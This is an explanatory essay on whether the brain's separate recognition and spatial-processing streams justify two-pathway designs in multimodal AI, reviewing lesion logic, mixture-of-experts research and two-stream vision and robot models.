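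The scores suggest that both parts are specialised, but they don't measure the size of the effect. A part whose removal lowered one test result by 4 points and the other by half a point would also score 0.78. A point may also mean different things on the two tests. If each recognition question has two possible answers, guessing earns about 50, so removing A has reduced recognition to chance. If each location question has ten possible answers, a robot without B still does far better than chance.

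The scores also don't show whether A and B are modules. Recognition loses 8 points without B, but B may do a little recognising itself, or A may have relied on corrections from B. The selectivity is the same in both cases, but A depends on B only in the second.

Like the lesion studies, the table is little help in tracing the 10 recognition mistakes that the intact robot makes. The totals don't even show which answers changed. When the location score falls from 90 to 85, the robot may have lost 5 correct answers and gained none, or lost 15 and gained 10.

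### Double dissociation without modules

The table shows a double dissociation, although each removal also somewhat impairs the other ability. Neuropsychologists have long treated this pattern as a sign of separate modules, but they also know several ways it can mislead.

One is what Shallice calls a resource artefact. Suppose that recognition and location both depend on a single system. A patient with mild damage to it scores 85 on recognition and 60 on location, while a patient with severe damage scores 20 and 35. The first patient does better at recognition than location and the second does the reverse, although they differ only in how much of the system they have lost. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, describes Shallice's safeguard, which is to compare the patients with each other on each task. Here the severely damaged patient is worse at both. In the ablation table, the version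 without A is worse at recognition and the version without B is worse at location, and different amounts of damage to one system cannot explain that.

A double dissociation can have explanations other than separate modules. Davies repeats Shallice's example of two people with blind spots. One sees well at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other has the reverse pattern. This is a perfect double dissociation, but nobody would say that the brain has one module for 9 degrees and another for 15.

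Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, gave the best-known counterexample, using a simulated neural network that reads words through their meaning. Patients had already shown this double dissociation. According to Bullinaria, a patient known as CAV read 55 per cent of abstract words but 36 per cent of concrete ones, while another, PW, read 67 per cent of concrete words but 13 per cent of abstract ones.

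In the network, units for letters activate units for features of meaning through a layer in between. A loop of "clean-up" units then adjusts a roughly correct set of features towards the exact set for a word. Concrete words have more features than abstract ones. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the loop therefore helps more with concrete words, which depend less on the incoming connections. When Plaut cut connections from the letters, the network mostly got worse at abstract words, whereas cutting connections to the clean-up units mostly made it worse at concrete words.

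Both kinds of word use both sets of connections, so the network does not have one module for abstract words and another for concrete words, although these results alone might suggest that it does. The two sets are still specialised, since they contribute to different degrees, and for this reason Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is largely about terminology.

Plaut's single lesions were less consistent than the averages, as random damage to the same set of connections sometimes harmed abstract words more and sometimes concrete ones. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, looked for the same effect in a simpler network with no layer between letters and meanings. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and randomly cut 10 to 80 per cent of the connections. After damage to the connections from letters to meanings, most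 copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. After damage to the connections among the meaning units, nearly all did worse on concrete words.

Chance may explain the exceptions. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) argues that apparent double dissociations in a single network can be the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage enough copies of the network and pick out the extreme cases, they will find some of each kind. Bullinaria adds that small networks make this worse, because one unit can contribute so much to an answer that it acts as a module. In his simulations with Nick Chater, the double dissociations became single ones as the networks grew. He warns that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to avoid the problem.

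Chance does not explain the difference between the averages for the two sets of connections, though, so Plaut's main point holds. But one ablation of one trained model is equivalent to a study of a single patient, so an engineer should not conclude much from it.

### When damage changes the intact parts

Inferences from lesions usually assume that the undamaged parts keep working as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this the "locality" assumption and argued that it is probably wrong in general. One of her examples was the loss of knowledge about living things. A patient known as JBR could identify 90 per cent of pictures of nonliving things but only 6 per cent of pictures of living things, and other patients showed the reverse pattern.

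Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, reproduced both patterns in a network that had no division between living and nonliving things. It stored meanings in 60 visual units, for what things look like, and 20 functional units, for what they do or are for. Living things used on average about 16 visual and 2 functional units, and nonliving things about 9 visual and 7 functional. The intact network always matched names and pictures correctly. Destroying 99 per cent of the visual units reduced its accuracy to 5 per cent for living things and 73 per cent for nonliving things. Destroying 99 per cent of the functional units also reduced its accuracy for nonliving things to 73 per cent, but left it at 100 per cent for living things.

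A set of units can have a perfect selectivity score without being a module. The functional units score 1 for nonliving things, but removing the visual units reduces the network's performance on nonliving things as much as removing the functional units does. The functional units also store some information about living things.

After destroying visual units, Farah and McClelland found that the intact functional units no longer settled into the right pattern, especially for living things. Each unit needs support from others to reach its correct value, and for living things most of that support had come from the visual units. This may be why people who forget what animals look like often also forget what those animals do. The same effect could mislead an engineer tracing a fault, who would find wrong values in the functional units even though those units were undamaged.

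The replies to Farah disagreed about how much to give up. Plaut (1994), in *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption*, directed the challenge at a strong form of modularity. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) pointed out that many neuropsychologists already did without the locality assumption and could do so without accepting that the brain spreads each piece of knowledge over many units. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, questioned how Farah's models violated the assumption.

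Davies offers a more general defence. Double dissociations can make the existence of modules more likely without proving it, and scientific evidence rarely does more than that for any theory. In the 1960s, most psychologists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The patient HM fitted this view, since he could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to memory. Then researchers described KF, who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Shallice's first reaction was that this was "theoretically impossible". The case made a second route into long-term memory much more plausible, without ruling out every other explanation.

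Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) also expected damage to remain informative about networks with blurred boundaries, and discussed two such models of spelling. Chater is more sceptical, and thinks each inference from damage has to be judged on its own merits, alongside other evidence. That is a sensible rule for engineers, who can look up how the parts connect and repeat the damage as often as they like.

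Researchers also have to choose how to damage a network. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) compares five methods: cutting connections, adding noise to their strengths, removing units, adding noise to the units' activity, and weakening all the connections by the same factor. An earlier group, led by Matthew Lambon Ralph, had reported that noise in the connections harmed a network's naming of animals more than its naming of artefacts, while cutting connections harmed both. The group took this as a clue to why two brain diseases affect knowledge differently.

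Guest and colleagues tried to replicate the result twice and succeeded once. The difference came from the items they used to train the network. With an older training set for the same model, cutting connections impaired performance on artefacts more than on animals. The number of features per item and how features occurred together could change the outcome, even though the network's design stayed the same. In a second model, which simulated routine sequences of actions, every method of damage except weakening all the connections had much the same effect. A dissociation can therefore reflect the training data or the method of damage as much as the network's structure.

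### Experts that don't match human categories

Mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large language models, are a harder case. They contain many small networks called experts, and it is tempting to think of these as modules for different subjects. For each token, a router scores the experts in a layer and selects a few of them. The layer's output is

*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*),

where *x* is the token's vector, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. The weight is zero for every expert that the router does not select, so those experts need not run. Developers adopted the design mainly because it saves computation. In one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, only about 6 per cent of a layer's experts run for any one token.

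An expert is easy to switch off, and it does not receive output from the other experts in its layer. But its input contains contributions from earlier layers, and it acquired its role during joint training, without anyone having to assign it a subject.

Researchers disagree about what the experts do, partly because they measure different things. Many count how often the router selects each expert for text from a labelled source, such as computer code from GitHub. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) points out that the label applies to the whole source, while the router chooses experts for each token. So an English comment in a program would count as code. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that the router keeps using whatever the subject. It also cites 2025 studies in which experts often served several unrelated purposes and the router's choices matched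 human subject categories only weakly.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts do specialise, but in narrower tasks than "biology" or "code". One expert, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts by trying to predict from a few neurons, or even one, whether a concept was present. Single neurons in experts predicted this better than single neurons in the corresponding layers of ordinary models, and the advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time.

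The comparison may favour the experts somewhat, because Herbst and colleagues tested every expert in every layer and kept the best result, and a mixture-of-experts model offers far more candidates than an ordinary one. They also tested experts only on tokens that the router had sent them, so the router had already done some of the sorting. However, other evidence also indicates that the specialisation is narrow. *SAE Interprets MoE* measured each expert's contribution to features of the text and found that experts divide up broad subjects, with some handling Java and others handling code for web pages. A single expert may still not be the right unit to study. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) notes that experts can take part in several subjects, and looks for specialised neurons within and across experts.

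The router's choice also doesn't show how much an expert matters. Herbst and colleagues point out that an expert can receive a token and add almost nothing to the result. *What Gets Activated* (2026) therefore distinguishes "domain experts", which the router selects mainly for one subject, from "driver experts", whose routing weights strongly affect the model's output when researchers change them.

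In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii (2026) tested such effects with very simple experts, each of which can push the result in only one direction. Steering the model towards an expert for time raised the probability of time-related words by a median of 321 per cent across 44 prompts. Suppressing an expert for geography lowered the probability of geographic words by 23 per cent. That expert contributes to geography, but most of the probability remained without it, so it isn't the only part of the model that handles the subject.

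Two experts in a vision model might not divide their work into "what" and "where". Training could produce any division that reduces the error, such as printed text in one expert and everything else in the other. To get a what/where division, a designer would probably have to impose it by giving the experts different inputs, training them on different tasks or fixing the router's choices.

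## Why recognition and spatial processing might be split

The second premise is that the brain separates recognition from spatial processing because the split helps the computation. Lesions and brain scans can't test this, since nobody can compare a normal brain with one that does both in a single stream. Researchers have built artificial networks with one pathway or two and compared how they learn. The networks with two pathways often do better, though sometimes for reasons that have little to do with recognition or spatial processing.

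### How the two tasks conflict

A system that recognises a cup should give the same output wherever the cup is and however large it looks, while a system that reaches for the cup needs a different output for each position. In 1977 Charles Gross and Mishkin suggested that a division of labour helps the brain identify an object regardless of its position. They pointed to cells in the inferior temporal cortex, which typically respond to things across about 25 degrees of the visual field.

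O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues (1990), in *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties*, noted a problem with this account. Cells in the parietal cortex respond over similarly large areas, yet seem to encode location. The difference may lie in where each cell responds most strongly. For temporal cells this is nearly always the centre of gaze, whereas the peaks of parietal cells are scattered. Several broadly tuned cells with different peaks can together give a precise location, much as three broadly tuned types of cone in the eye let people see millions of colours. In the paper's simulation, which used 24 input units and a single point of light on a 7 × 7 grid, the network learned to report the point's coordinates more easily when more of the peaks lay away from the centre.

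In a network that learns both tasks, the conflict shows up in the gradients. A gradient gives, for each weight (the strength of a connection), how much the error would rise if the weight increased slightly. Training then moves the weight the other way. Suppose that a feature in a late layer changes by *w* whenever an object moves one step to the right. The best value for recognition is *w* = 0, because position should make no difference. Let the best value for reaching be *w* = 1, so that the feature follows the object exactly. If each task's error is the squared distance from its best value, the errors and gradients are

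recognition: error *w*², gradient 2*w*

reaching: error (1 − *w*)², gradient −2(1 − *w*).

At *w* = 0.5 the two tasks' gradients are +1 and −1, so they cancel and training stops with an error of 0.25 on each task. With a separate feature for each task, both errors could fall to zero.

A real network has a gradient for each of its many weights, and the two tasks may agree about some weights and not others. A common measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of gradients,

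cos θ = (*g*₁ · *g*₂) / (|*g*₁| |*g*₂|),

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. If recognition gives (3, 1) for two weights and reaching gives (−3, 1), the cosine is −0.8. The combined gradient is (0, 2), so training changes only the weight on which the tasks agree.

This explanation has a gap, because a layer with enough units can hold both kinds of feature. In a single-pathway network, the recognition output could use one set of features and the reaching output another, with the unwanted connections reduced to zero. An unsplit network can therefore compute anything that a split network with the same units can. If the split improves accuracy, it must do so by making a good solution easier to learn.

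A network can also recognize objects without discarding their position. In *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective*, Han and Sereno (2024) trained two separate networks on pictures of clothes, one to identify the object and the other to report its location and orientation. They could decode some spatial information from the identity network and some identity information from the spatial one. The networks were not connected, so by analogy the shape signals in the brain's dorsal stream need not all come from the ventral stream.

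### Small networks in 1989 and 1991

In *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989) made the first well-known comparison of networks with shared and split hidden units. Each network received an image of one of nine simple shapes at one of nine places on a small grid and had to identify both the shape and its location. It had a single layer of hidden units between input and output. In some networks every hidden unit fed both answers, while in others some units fed only the shape answer and the rest fed only the location answer.

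The split networks learned better "only under some circumstances". Each stream needed enough hidden units for its task, and O'Reilly and colleagues describe the advantage as depending on the right proportion of units in each. A poor division leaves one stream short of units that the other doesn't need, whereas an unsplit network can allocate its units during training.

The right division was probably uneven, because the location task was much easier. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, point out that the task was linearly separable with these images, so a network could find the location from a weighted sum of the inputs, without hidden units. The result might have been different with cluttered photographs, where a system has to separate an object from its background before locating it.

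Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991) asked whether a network could find the division by itself. Jacobs and Jordan applied a later version of their design to the same shapes and places. It has three expert networks, with 36, 18 and no hidden units, and a gating network that weights their answers, much like the router in the mixture-of-experts models that descend from this work. During training, the experts compete. The share of the correction that expert *i* receives is

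*h*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ exp(−|*y*\* − *y*ᵢ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σⱼ *g*ⱼ exp(−|*y*\* − *y*ⱼ|² / 2σⱼ²),

where *y*\* is the right answer, *y*ᵢ is the expert's answer, *g*ᵢ is the weight from the gating network and σᵢ sets how quickly the share falls as the error grows. An expert that is slightly better at a task at the start gets more of the correction for it and so becomes better still. The gating network also learns to give that expert more weight.

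Although one of the larger experts could have learned both tasks, an expert with hidden units always learned to recognise the shapes, and the expert with none always learned to locate them. The competition matched each task to a network of suitable complexity. But an extra input specified which task to do at each step, so the system did not discover the distinction between "what" and "where" itself. In another test, with a simulated robot arm, the experts divided their work between light, medium and heavy loads. Competition seems to produce whatever division suits the training problem.

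### Tasks that share features

Later experiments used much larger networks. Scholte, Losch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions*, proposed that separation depends on how closely two tasks are related. They trained two copies of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on about half a million photographs with three-letter labels printed over them. Both copies had to identify the object in each photograph from 234 specific categories. One copy also had to name the object's broader category, out of 15, a closely related task. The other also had to read the label, which has little to do with the object.

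Scholte and colleagues then estimated how much each feature contributed to each task by averaging out its effect and checking how the classifications changed. In the network trained on related tasks, most features in every layer contributed to both tasks. In the network trained on unrelated tasks, sharing declined towards the later layers, although every layer still had some features that served both tasks. Features in the first layer were also shared less than the researchers had expected, perhaps because reading the labels required little more than detecting horizontal and vertical lines.

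The network with unrelated tasks was slightly worse at naming specific categories: the right answer was missing from its five best guesses 15.2 per cent of the time, against 14.0 per cent for the other network. The unrelated tasks may have interfered with each other, or learning the broader categories may have helped the other network with the specific ones. Neither network had to locate or grasp anything, so the experiment is relevant to the two streams only if recognition and action are as unrelated as objects and printed labels, which Scholte and colleagues assume is mostly the case.

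*From Tasks to Topology* describes a more direct test, in which a single network with no built-in separate pathways learned to classify three-dimensional objects and predict how to grasp them. Shapley values measured each feature's contribution by averaging the effect of adding it to many different combinations of the others. Features specific to perception or to action developed gradually with depth and formed two functionally distinct pathways, with rich communication between them. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2023) reports a similar result for faces, which a network learned to process separately from other objects without any built-in division.

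These results support the idea that different tasks need different late features. They also weaken the case for building the split in advance, because training can produce one anyway.

### One objective or two

In the experiments so far, the researchers trained networks on two tasks and so supplied the distinction between recognition and spatial processing themselves. Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021), in *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, used only one objective, predicting how a video would continue. They compared a network with a single pathway to one that split into two identical pathways after the first layer and merged at the end. Each of these pathways had half as many channels as the single one, so both networks had the same total per layer.

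To compare the networks with brains, they used recordings from five visual areas in mice watching films. Within each brain area and each network layer, they measured how similar the responses to every pair of clips were, and checked whether the similarities in the brain matched those in the network. The network with a single pathway resembled the more ventral areas but not the most dorsal one. In the network with two pathways, one became more like the ventral areas and the other more like the dorsal areas, although both had the same initial design.

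Bakhtiari and colleagues think prediction requires two incompatible kinds of feature, one that represents an object's shape regardless of how it moves and another that represents motion regardless of shape. In a single pathway, the two compete for capacity, and shape features may dominate because they reduce the prediction error more. Adding a third pathway did not improve the model's match to the brain.

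The ventral-like pathway was better at categorising objects, and the dorsal-like pathway was better at judging which of four directions a cloud of dots was moving in. When only 20 per cent of the dots moved together, the dorsal-like pathway was right almost 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Showing more frames improved its answers but not those of the ventral-like pathway.

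The split did not improve accuracy on the prediction task, though. The right continuation was among the network's top three choices 93.5 per cent of the time with two pathways and 94.6 per cent with one, a difference that was not significant. The split network was more efficient because it used about a third fewer weights, 285,000 instead of 435,000.

The division also depended on the training objective. When Bakhtiari and colleagues trained the same two-pathway network to name the action in each video, both pathways became ventral-like, so two pathways and moving images are not enough to produce the division. The comparison with mice is a limitation, because their streams are less distinct than those of primates.

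In *A Dual-Stream Neural Network Explains the Functional Segregation...*, Choi, Han and colleagues (2023) compared a two-branch model with brain scans of people watching the same film as the model. One branch, WhereCNN, takes in the whole scene at low detail and learns where to look next. The other, WhatCNN, takes in a smaller area around the point of gaze and learns to recognise what is there. WhereCNN matched the dorsal stream better, and WhatCNN matched the ventral stream better.

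The branches differed in both their input and their learning objective, and Choi and colleagues found that the objective accounted for most of the difference in how well they matched the brain. This suggests that giving two streams the eye's two kinds of input may not make them specialise much if both are trained on the same objective. Bakhtiari and colleagues' network is a partial exception, because its pathways specialised while sharing an input and an objective, though that objective seems to have required two kinds of feature.

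The two models reach a similar division by different means, so at most they show that either means would be enough to produce it. A good match between a model and the brain doesn't show that the division in the brain has the same cause.

### Fewer weights or less interference

Splitting a network into two pathways can reduce the number of weights, whether or not the tasks conflict. Suppose two successive layers each have 200 units. If every unit in one connects to every unit in the next, there are 200 × 200 = 40,000 weights. Splitting each layer into two separate groups of 100 leaves 2 × 100 × 100 = 20,000. A network with fewer weights is often easier to train and needs fewer examples.

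Han and Sereno give this as one possible reason for their results. Their networks had to identify and locate several items of clothing in one picture. The two-pathway network trained faster and reached higher accuracy than a single-pathway network with the same number of units, and its advantage grew with the number of items. But Han and Sereno first trained the two pathways separately, then froze them and trained only the layers that combined their outputs, so part of the advantage may have come from this procedure.

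In further simulations, Han and Sereno tested every pairing of four properties: identity, brightness, orientation and location. In their preliminary results, separate pathways were more accurate for every pair. If this holds, the advantage isn't specific to "what" and "where", and the same reasoning would support a separate stream for brightness. The result supports using fewer connections more than it supports dividing vision the way the brain does.

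Separate pathways also create what researchers call the binding problem. If one outputs "shirt, shoe" and the other outputs "left, right", a later stage has to work out which item is where. Han and Sereno say this becomes exponentially harder as the number of objects grows. They reduced the problem by training the identity pathway to list the items in a fixed order, from top left to bottom right. This improved accuracy by giving the identity pathway some information about location, so the two pathways' roles were no longer fully separate.

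In *Computational Advantages of Pathway Specialization for Object Recognition and Visually-guided Grasping*, Mirebrahimi, Plaut and Behrmann (2026) controlled for size by matching the capacity of their one-pathway and two-pathway networks. They made about 150,000 images of some 450 naturalistic objects in different positions, sizes and orientations. Each image was labeled with the object's category and a pair of points for grasping it. The two-pathway network split only in its later layers.

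The split network learned to grasp in significantly fewer passes through the training data than the single-pathway network, and it learned to categorise as quickly and as accurately as a network trained only to categorise. Mirebrahimi and colleagues examined the gradients and found that the late split reduced interference between the tasks while the early layers still learned features useful to both.

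Sharing had benefits too. With unfamiliar viewpoints or unfamiliar objects from known categories, both networks that learned the two tasks together improved more at grasping than one that learned only to grasp. With entirely new categories, only the split network kept this advantage. Separating the pathways from the first layer might lose some of that advantage.

Mirebrahimi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for the computational part of premise 2, because they compared networks of matched capacity and traced the gain to less interference. However, they presented the work as a conference poster, and their abstract doesn't give the size of the effects. The main benefit was faster learning, which matters less to a company that trains a model once and uses it for years. The tasks were recognition and grasping, so the result supports the "perception versus action" division more directly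 than "what versus where".

### What the ReGraph ablations measure

*ReGraph* reports comparisons that look like further evidence for two streams. The paper mainly studies how general knowledge of spatial relations might arise in the brain, but it also includes ablations on a practical task. In this task, the model classifies short videos into 33 actions, such as pushing something from left to right.

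| Version | Pieces of video | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ventral stream only | 2,352 | 60.38% |
| Dorsal stream only | 2,352 | 71.69% |
| Two streams with the same input format, not connected | 4,840 | 69.78% |
| Two streams with different input, not connected | 4,704 | 72.25% |
| Two streams with different input, dorsal signals sent to ventral | 4,704 | 74.57% |

*ReGraph* takes the full model's 2.88-point lead over the dorsal stream alone as confirmation that coupling the streams helps, but the full model also receives twice as many pieces of video. The paper describes the budget as fixed at about 4,800 pieces, which is true only of the two-stream versions. A fairer test would compare the full model with a single stream that also received about 4,700 pieces.

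Having two streams evidently doesn't help much by itself here. Without the connection between them, the two streams beat the dorsal stream alone by only 0.56 points, despite having twice the input. When both received the same format, five grey frames each, they did worse than the dorsal stream alone.

Adding the connection raised accuracy by 2.32 points. This comparison is cleaner because the amount of input stayed the same. The gain came from letting dorsal signals influence the ventral stream, which makes the streams less separate. In a further test with unfamiliar objects, a simple classifier identified the action from the third ventral layer 95.9 per cent of the time with the connection and 59.2 per cent without it. The information the ventral stream needed to generalise apparently came from the dorsal stream.

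The ablations also can't show whether separation prevents interference between recognition and spatial processing, because the model has only one task. The streams also began with different abilities, because *ReGraph* built the dorsal stream from networks already trained to estimate depth, motion and which parts of an image stand out, and the ventral stream from one trained on objects. VideoMAE, a standard video model without the two streams, got the best result in the comparison, 80.4 per cent. This doesn't show that two streams are harmful, because the models differ in many other ways.

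### Wiring, evolution and a single objective

Even if a split helps a network learn, the brain may have two streams for another reason, such as the limited room for connections that Sheth and Young describe. Short connections take up less room, which favors placing cells that work together close to each other. Scholte and colleagues combine this with their account of unrelated tasks, proposing that the tasks make the features differ and the limits on wiring separate them in space. In their network, the features for objects and for printed labels were mixed together within each layer, because the units have no physical distance between them. In a brain, pressure to keep connections short would push two such groups of cells apart.

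Finzi et al. (2022), in *Topographic DCNNs Trained on a Single Self-Supervised Task*, went further and asked whether a spatial constraint could produce the streams without any difference in tasks. A topographic network gives each unit a position on a simulated sheet of cortex. Training minimises

total error = task error + α × spatial error,

where the spatial error is larger when neighbouring units respond differently, and α sets how much this counts. The constraint stands in for short wiring, on the assumption that cells with similar responses need to connect more. Margalit et al. tested the same kind of framework on organisation within the ventral stream.

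With a suitable α, the weight given to keeping similar cells together, a network trained on a single objective reproduced the separation into streams. It matched human brain scans better when it learned from images without labels. Finzi, Margalit and colleagues later tested this kind of network against a very large set of scans in *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*. It predicted both the brain's responses and their layout well, while models trained on a separate behaviour for each stream did poorly. They conclude that the streams arise from a balance between learning generally useful features and keeping similar cells together.

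*Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective* also derives object recognition and motion recognition from one goal, understanding how the world changes. It finds that the resulting features are spread continuously across the cortex, which fits the overlap between the streams better than a sharp division does.

Finzi and colleagues' conclusion is hard to reconcile with Choi and colleagues' finding that different objectives mattered most. One possible explanation is that a model of a stream may fit badly because its designers chose the wrong task. *STSBench* describes how Mineault and colleagues tried to predict responses in the motion area MT, comparing networks trained to estimate one's own movement with networks trained to recognise actions. They concluded that the dorsal stream is optimised for estimating one's own movement. Marvi and colleagues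 also leave open what kind of model would fit the dorsal and lateral streams better than their networks trained on photographs did. Until researchers have tried more tasks, the failure of a few task-specific models is weak evidence against the idea that the streams serve different purposes.

Another explanation is evolutionary. Goodale and Humphrey argue in *The objects of action and perception* that separate but interacting systems evolved for perceiving objects and for controlling actions directed at them. Natural selection could have favoured this split because it had a computational advantage, but the split might also be partly an accident of history. Evolution modifies existing brains and can't redesign them from scratch, so a workable arrangement may persist even if a merged one would do as well. Training a new network can't rule this out, because the network doesn't share that history.

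The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than premise 2. Separate late features can reduce interference and make learning more efficient, but nobody has shown that this is why the brain has two streams.

### What carries over to machines

The same interference occurs in any system that learns conflicting tasks with shared weights. Its severity depends on the tasks and the network's capacity, so an engineer should measure it in her own system. For the table-clearing robot, she could train one network to recognise objects and grasp them, then compute the cosine similarity between the two tasks' gradients at each layer. Strongly negative values in the later layers would be a reason to split the network there. If the values stayed near zero or above, there would be less interference for a split to remove.

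A system that only answers questions in text may have no separate grasping error to cause such a conflict. Training it on questions about names and positions could still produce opposing gradients, but answering a question such as "what is to the left of the plate?" requires both kinds of information. Interference is therefore a better argument for separate pathways in robots than in most vision-language models.

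The saving in weights also applies to multimodal AI, although it doesn't favour any particular division. Han and Sereno mention work in which modular networks used less energy on small computers with limited hardware. An engineer might get a similar saving by splitting a network into one part for indoor scenes and another for outdoor scenes.

Most of the wiring argument does not apply to software, where two units can exchange values wherever they sit in the network diagram, without a long physical fibre between them. Moving data between chips does take time and energy, but that is a reason to divide a system where little data has to cross, which may not be between "what" and "where". If Finzi and colleagues are right that the streams come from general learning under spatial constraints, a designer who copies them may be solving a problem that her machine doesn't have.

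Evolutionary history doesn't constrain engineers, but they also build on what already exists. *ReGraph* builds its dorsal stream from networks that other people had trained for depth and motion. Keeping these networks separate can save retraining, whether or not the brain does anything similar.

Scholte and colleagues suggest that separate streams might also protect one skill while another changes, in machines as well as animals. When a network learns a new task, training often overwrites the weights that an old task depends on, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Animals could face this problem too, because they rarely practise all their skills at once. Engineers face it when they update a robot already in use. If grasping has its own late layers, they can train those on a new gripper without changing the layers used for recognition.

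## Multimodal systems built with separate what and where pathways

The third premise is that multimodal AI faces the same problem as the brain and gains from the same split. Engineers have built many systems with separate pathways, but their comparisons often change several things at once. A second pathway usually adds input, weights or training data, and any of these could raise accuracy even without the separation.

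### Video networks and robots, 2014 to 2021

*Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes an influential early example of this design. The system names the action in a short video, such as hammering or brushing teeth. One network, the spatial stream, receives single frames. The other, the temporal stream, receives optical flow, which records how far and in what direction each point in the image moves between frames. A separate program computes the flow beforehand. Each network has its own weights and scores each candidate action, and the system combines the two sets of scores.

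On UCF-101, a set of about 13,000 videos of 101 actions, the spatial stream was right 73.0 per cent of the time, the temporal stream 83.7 per cent and the two combined 88.0 per cent, so the streams evidently make partly different mistakes. But the form of the input mattered more than the combination. Among networks trained from scratch, one that received a single frame scored 52.3 per cent, one that received 11 frames at once scored 56.4 per cent and one that received computed flow scored 81.0 per cent, even though the 11 frames also contain the motion. A system with only one stream could therefore benefit from computed flow too.

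Each stream gives its own answer, so a person can compare each answer with the correct one. Simonyan and Zisserman did this for hammering, the action with the worst results. The spatial stream confused hammering with head massage, perhaps because faces are prominent in both. The temporal stream confused it with brushing teeth, in which a hand also moves up and down.

In *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition*, Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2018) gave up this check in return for a system that is trained as a whole. Both pathways receive ordinary frames, but at different rates. In a typical version, the Slow pathway receives 4 frames from a 64-frame clip and the Fast pathway receives 32. The Fast pathway has an eighth as many channels and uses about a fifth of the total computation. Its features enter the Slow pathway at four points, and one classifier uses the final features of both,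 so neither pathway produces an answer of its own. The best version scored 79.8 per cent on Kinetics-400, another set of action videos, which was 5.9 points above the previous best system without pretraining on still images.

In robotics, Jang, Vijayanarasimhan and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Learning of Semantic Grasping*, applied the hypothesis to an arm that picks a requested kind of object out of a bin. For each movement the arm might make, a dorsal stream estimates the probability that the gripper will pick something up. A ventral stream estimates the probability that the thing will be of the right kind. The robot multiplies the two:

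*p*(right object) = *p*(grasp succeeds) × *p*(right kind, if the grasp succeeds).

A movement with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.27, so the robot would prefer one with 0.6 and 0.8, which scores 0.48.

In tests on real robots, models with two streams did better than models with one, and robots grasped better when the streams were fully separate than when they shared their early layers. Separation also let the streams learn from different data. A robot can tell without human help whether it has picked something up, so the dorsal stream could learn from 11 million images, even though only 330,000 of them were labeled with the kind of object.

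The two-stream system also beat a pipeline that first drew a box around the requested object and then planned a grasp. Worse training data may explain the pipeline's lower performance. Jang and colleagues had no suitable grasping images for training its classifier, so they used other pictures, and it recognised only 35 per cent of close-ups of unfamiliar objects. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that including a step an engineer can check, such as the box, reduces accuracy.

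*CLIPort* (2021) describes a robot that follows written instructions for tasks such as packing certain boxes. Its semantic stream starts from CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. Its spatial stream copies Transporter, an earlier robot network, and also receives depth data. Spatial features enter the semantic stream at several layers. The two streams then combine to produce a map that scores every pixel as a place to pick up or put down an object.

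The spatial stream alone levelled off at an average score of 50 out of 100 and the semantic stream alone at 76, while the two together passed 90. *CLIPort* concludes that both streams are crucial. But the spatial stream doesn't receive the instruction and the semantic stream doesn't receive depth data, so each alone lacks information that the tasks require. These scores can't show whether one stream with all the input would do as well.

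Some of the robot's mistakes also had causes outside both streams. In its few real-world demonstrations, yellow blocks had only gone into a blue bowl, and the robot then had trouble putting them into bowls of other colours. An engineer looking for a faulty stream would have missed this problem in the training data.

### How G²VLM joins two experts

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied the two-streams hypothesis to a vision-language model, *G²VLM*. They attribute the weak spatial abilities of such models to training on flat images and text, which never requires a model to reconstruct a scene in three dimensions. G²VLM therefore has a semantic expert (the "what pathway") and a geometric expert (the "where pathway"). They cite Goodale and Milner's 1992 paper for this division, but that paper argued for a division between perception and action.

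An image passes through two encoders. The semantic expert receives tokens from the encoder of Qwen2-VL-2B, an existing small vision-language model. The geometric expert receives tokens from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. Each expert has 28 layers with its own weights, but attention in every layer runs over the tokens of both experts, so a word in the question can pick up information from either encoder. Small extra networks turn the geometric expert's final vectors into the camera's position and direction, and a three-dimensional position for every pixel.

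In the first stage of training, Hu and colleagues kept the semantic expert frozen and trained the geometric expert from scratch on scenes with known geometry. Training minimised

geometry error = point error + 0.2 × camera error + surface error.

The point error measures how far the pixels' estimated positions are from the true ones. The camera error compares the estimated and true movement of the camera between views, and the surface error compares the estimated and true directions in which surfaces face.

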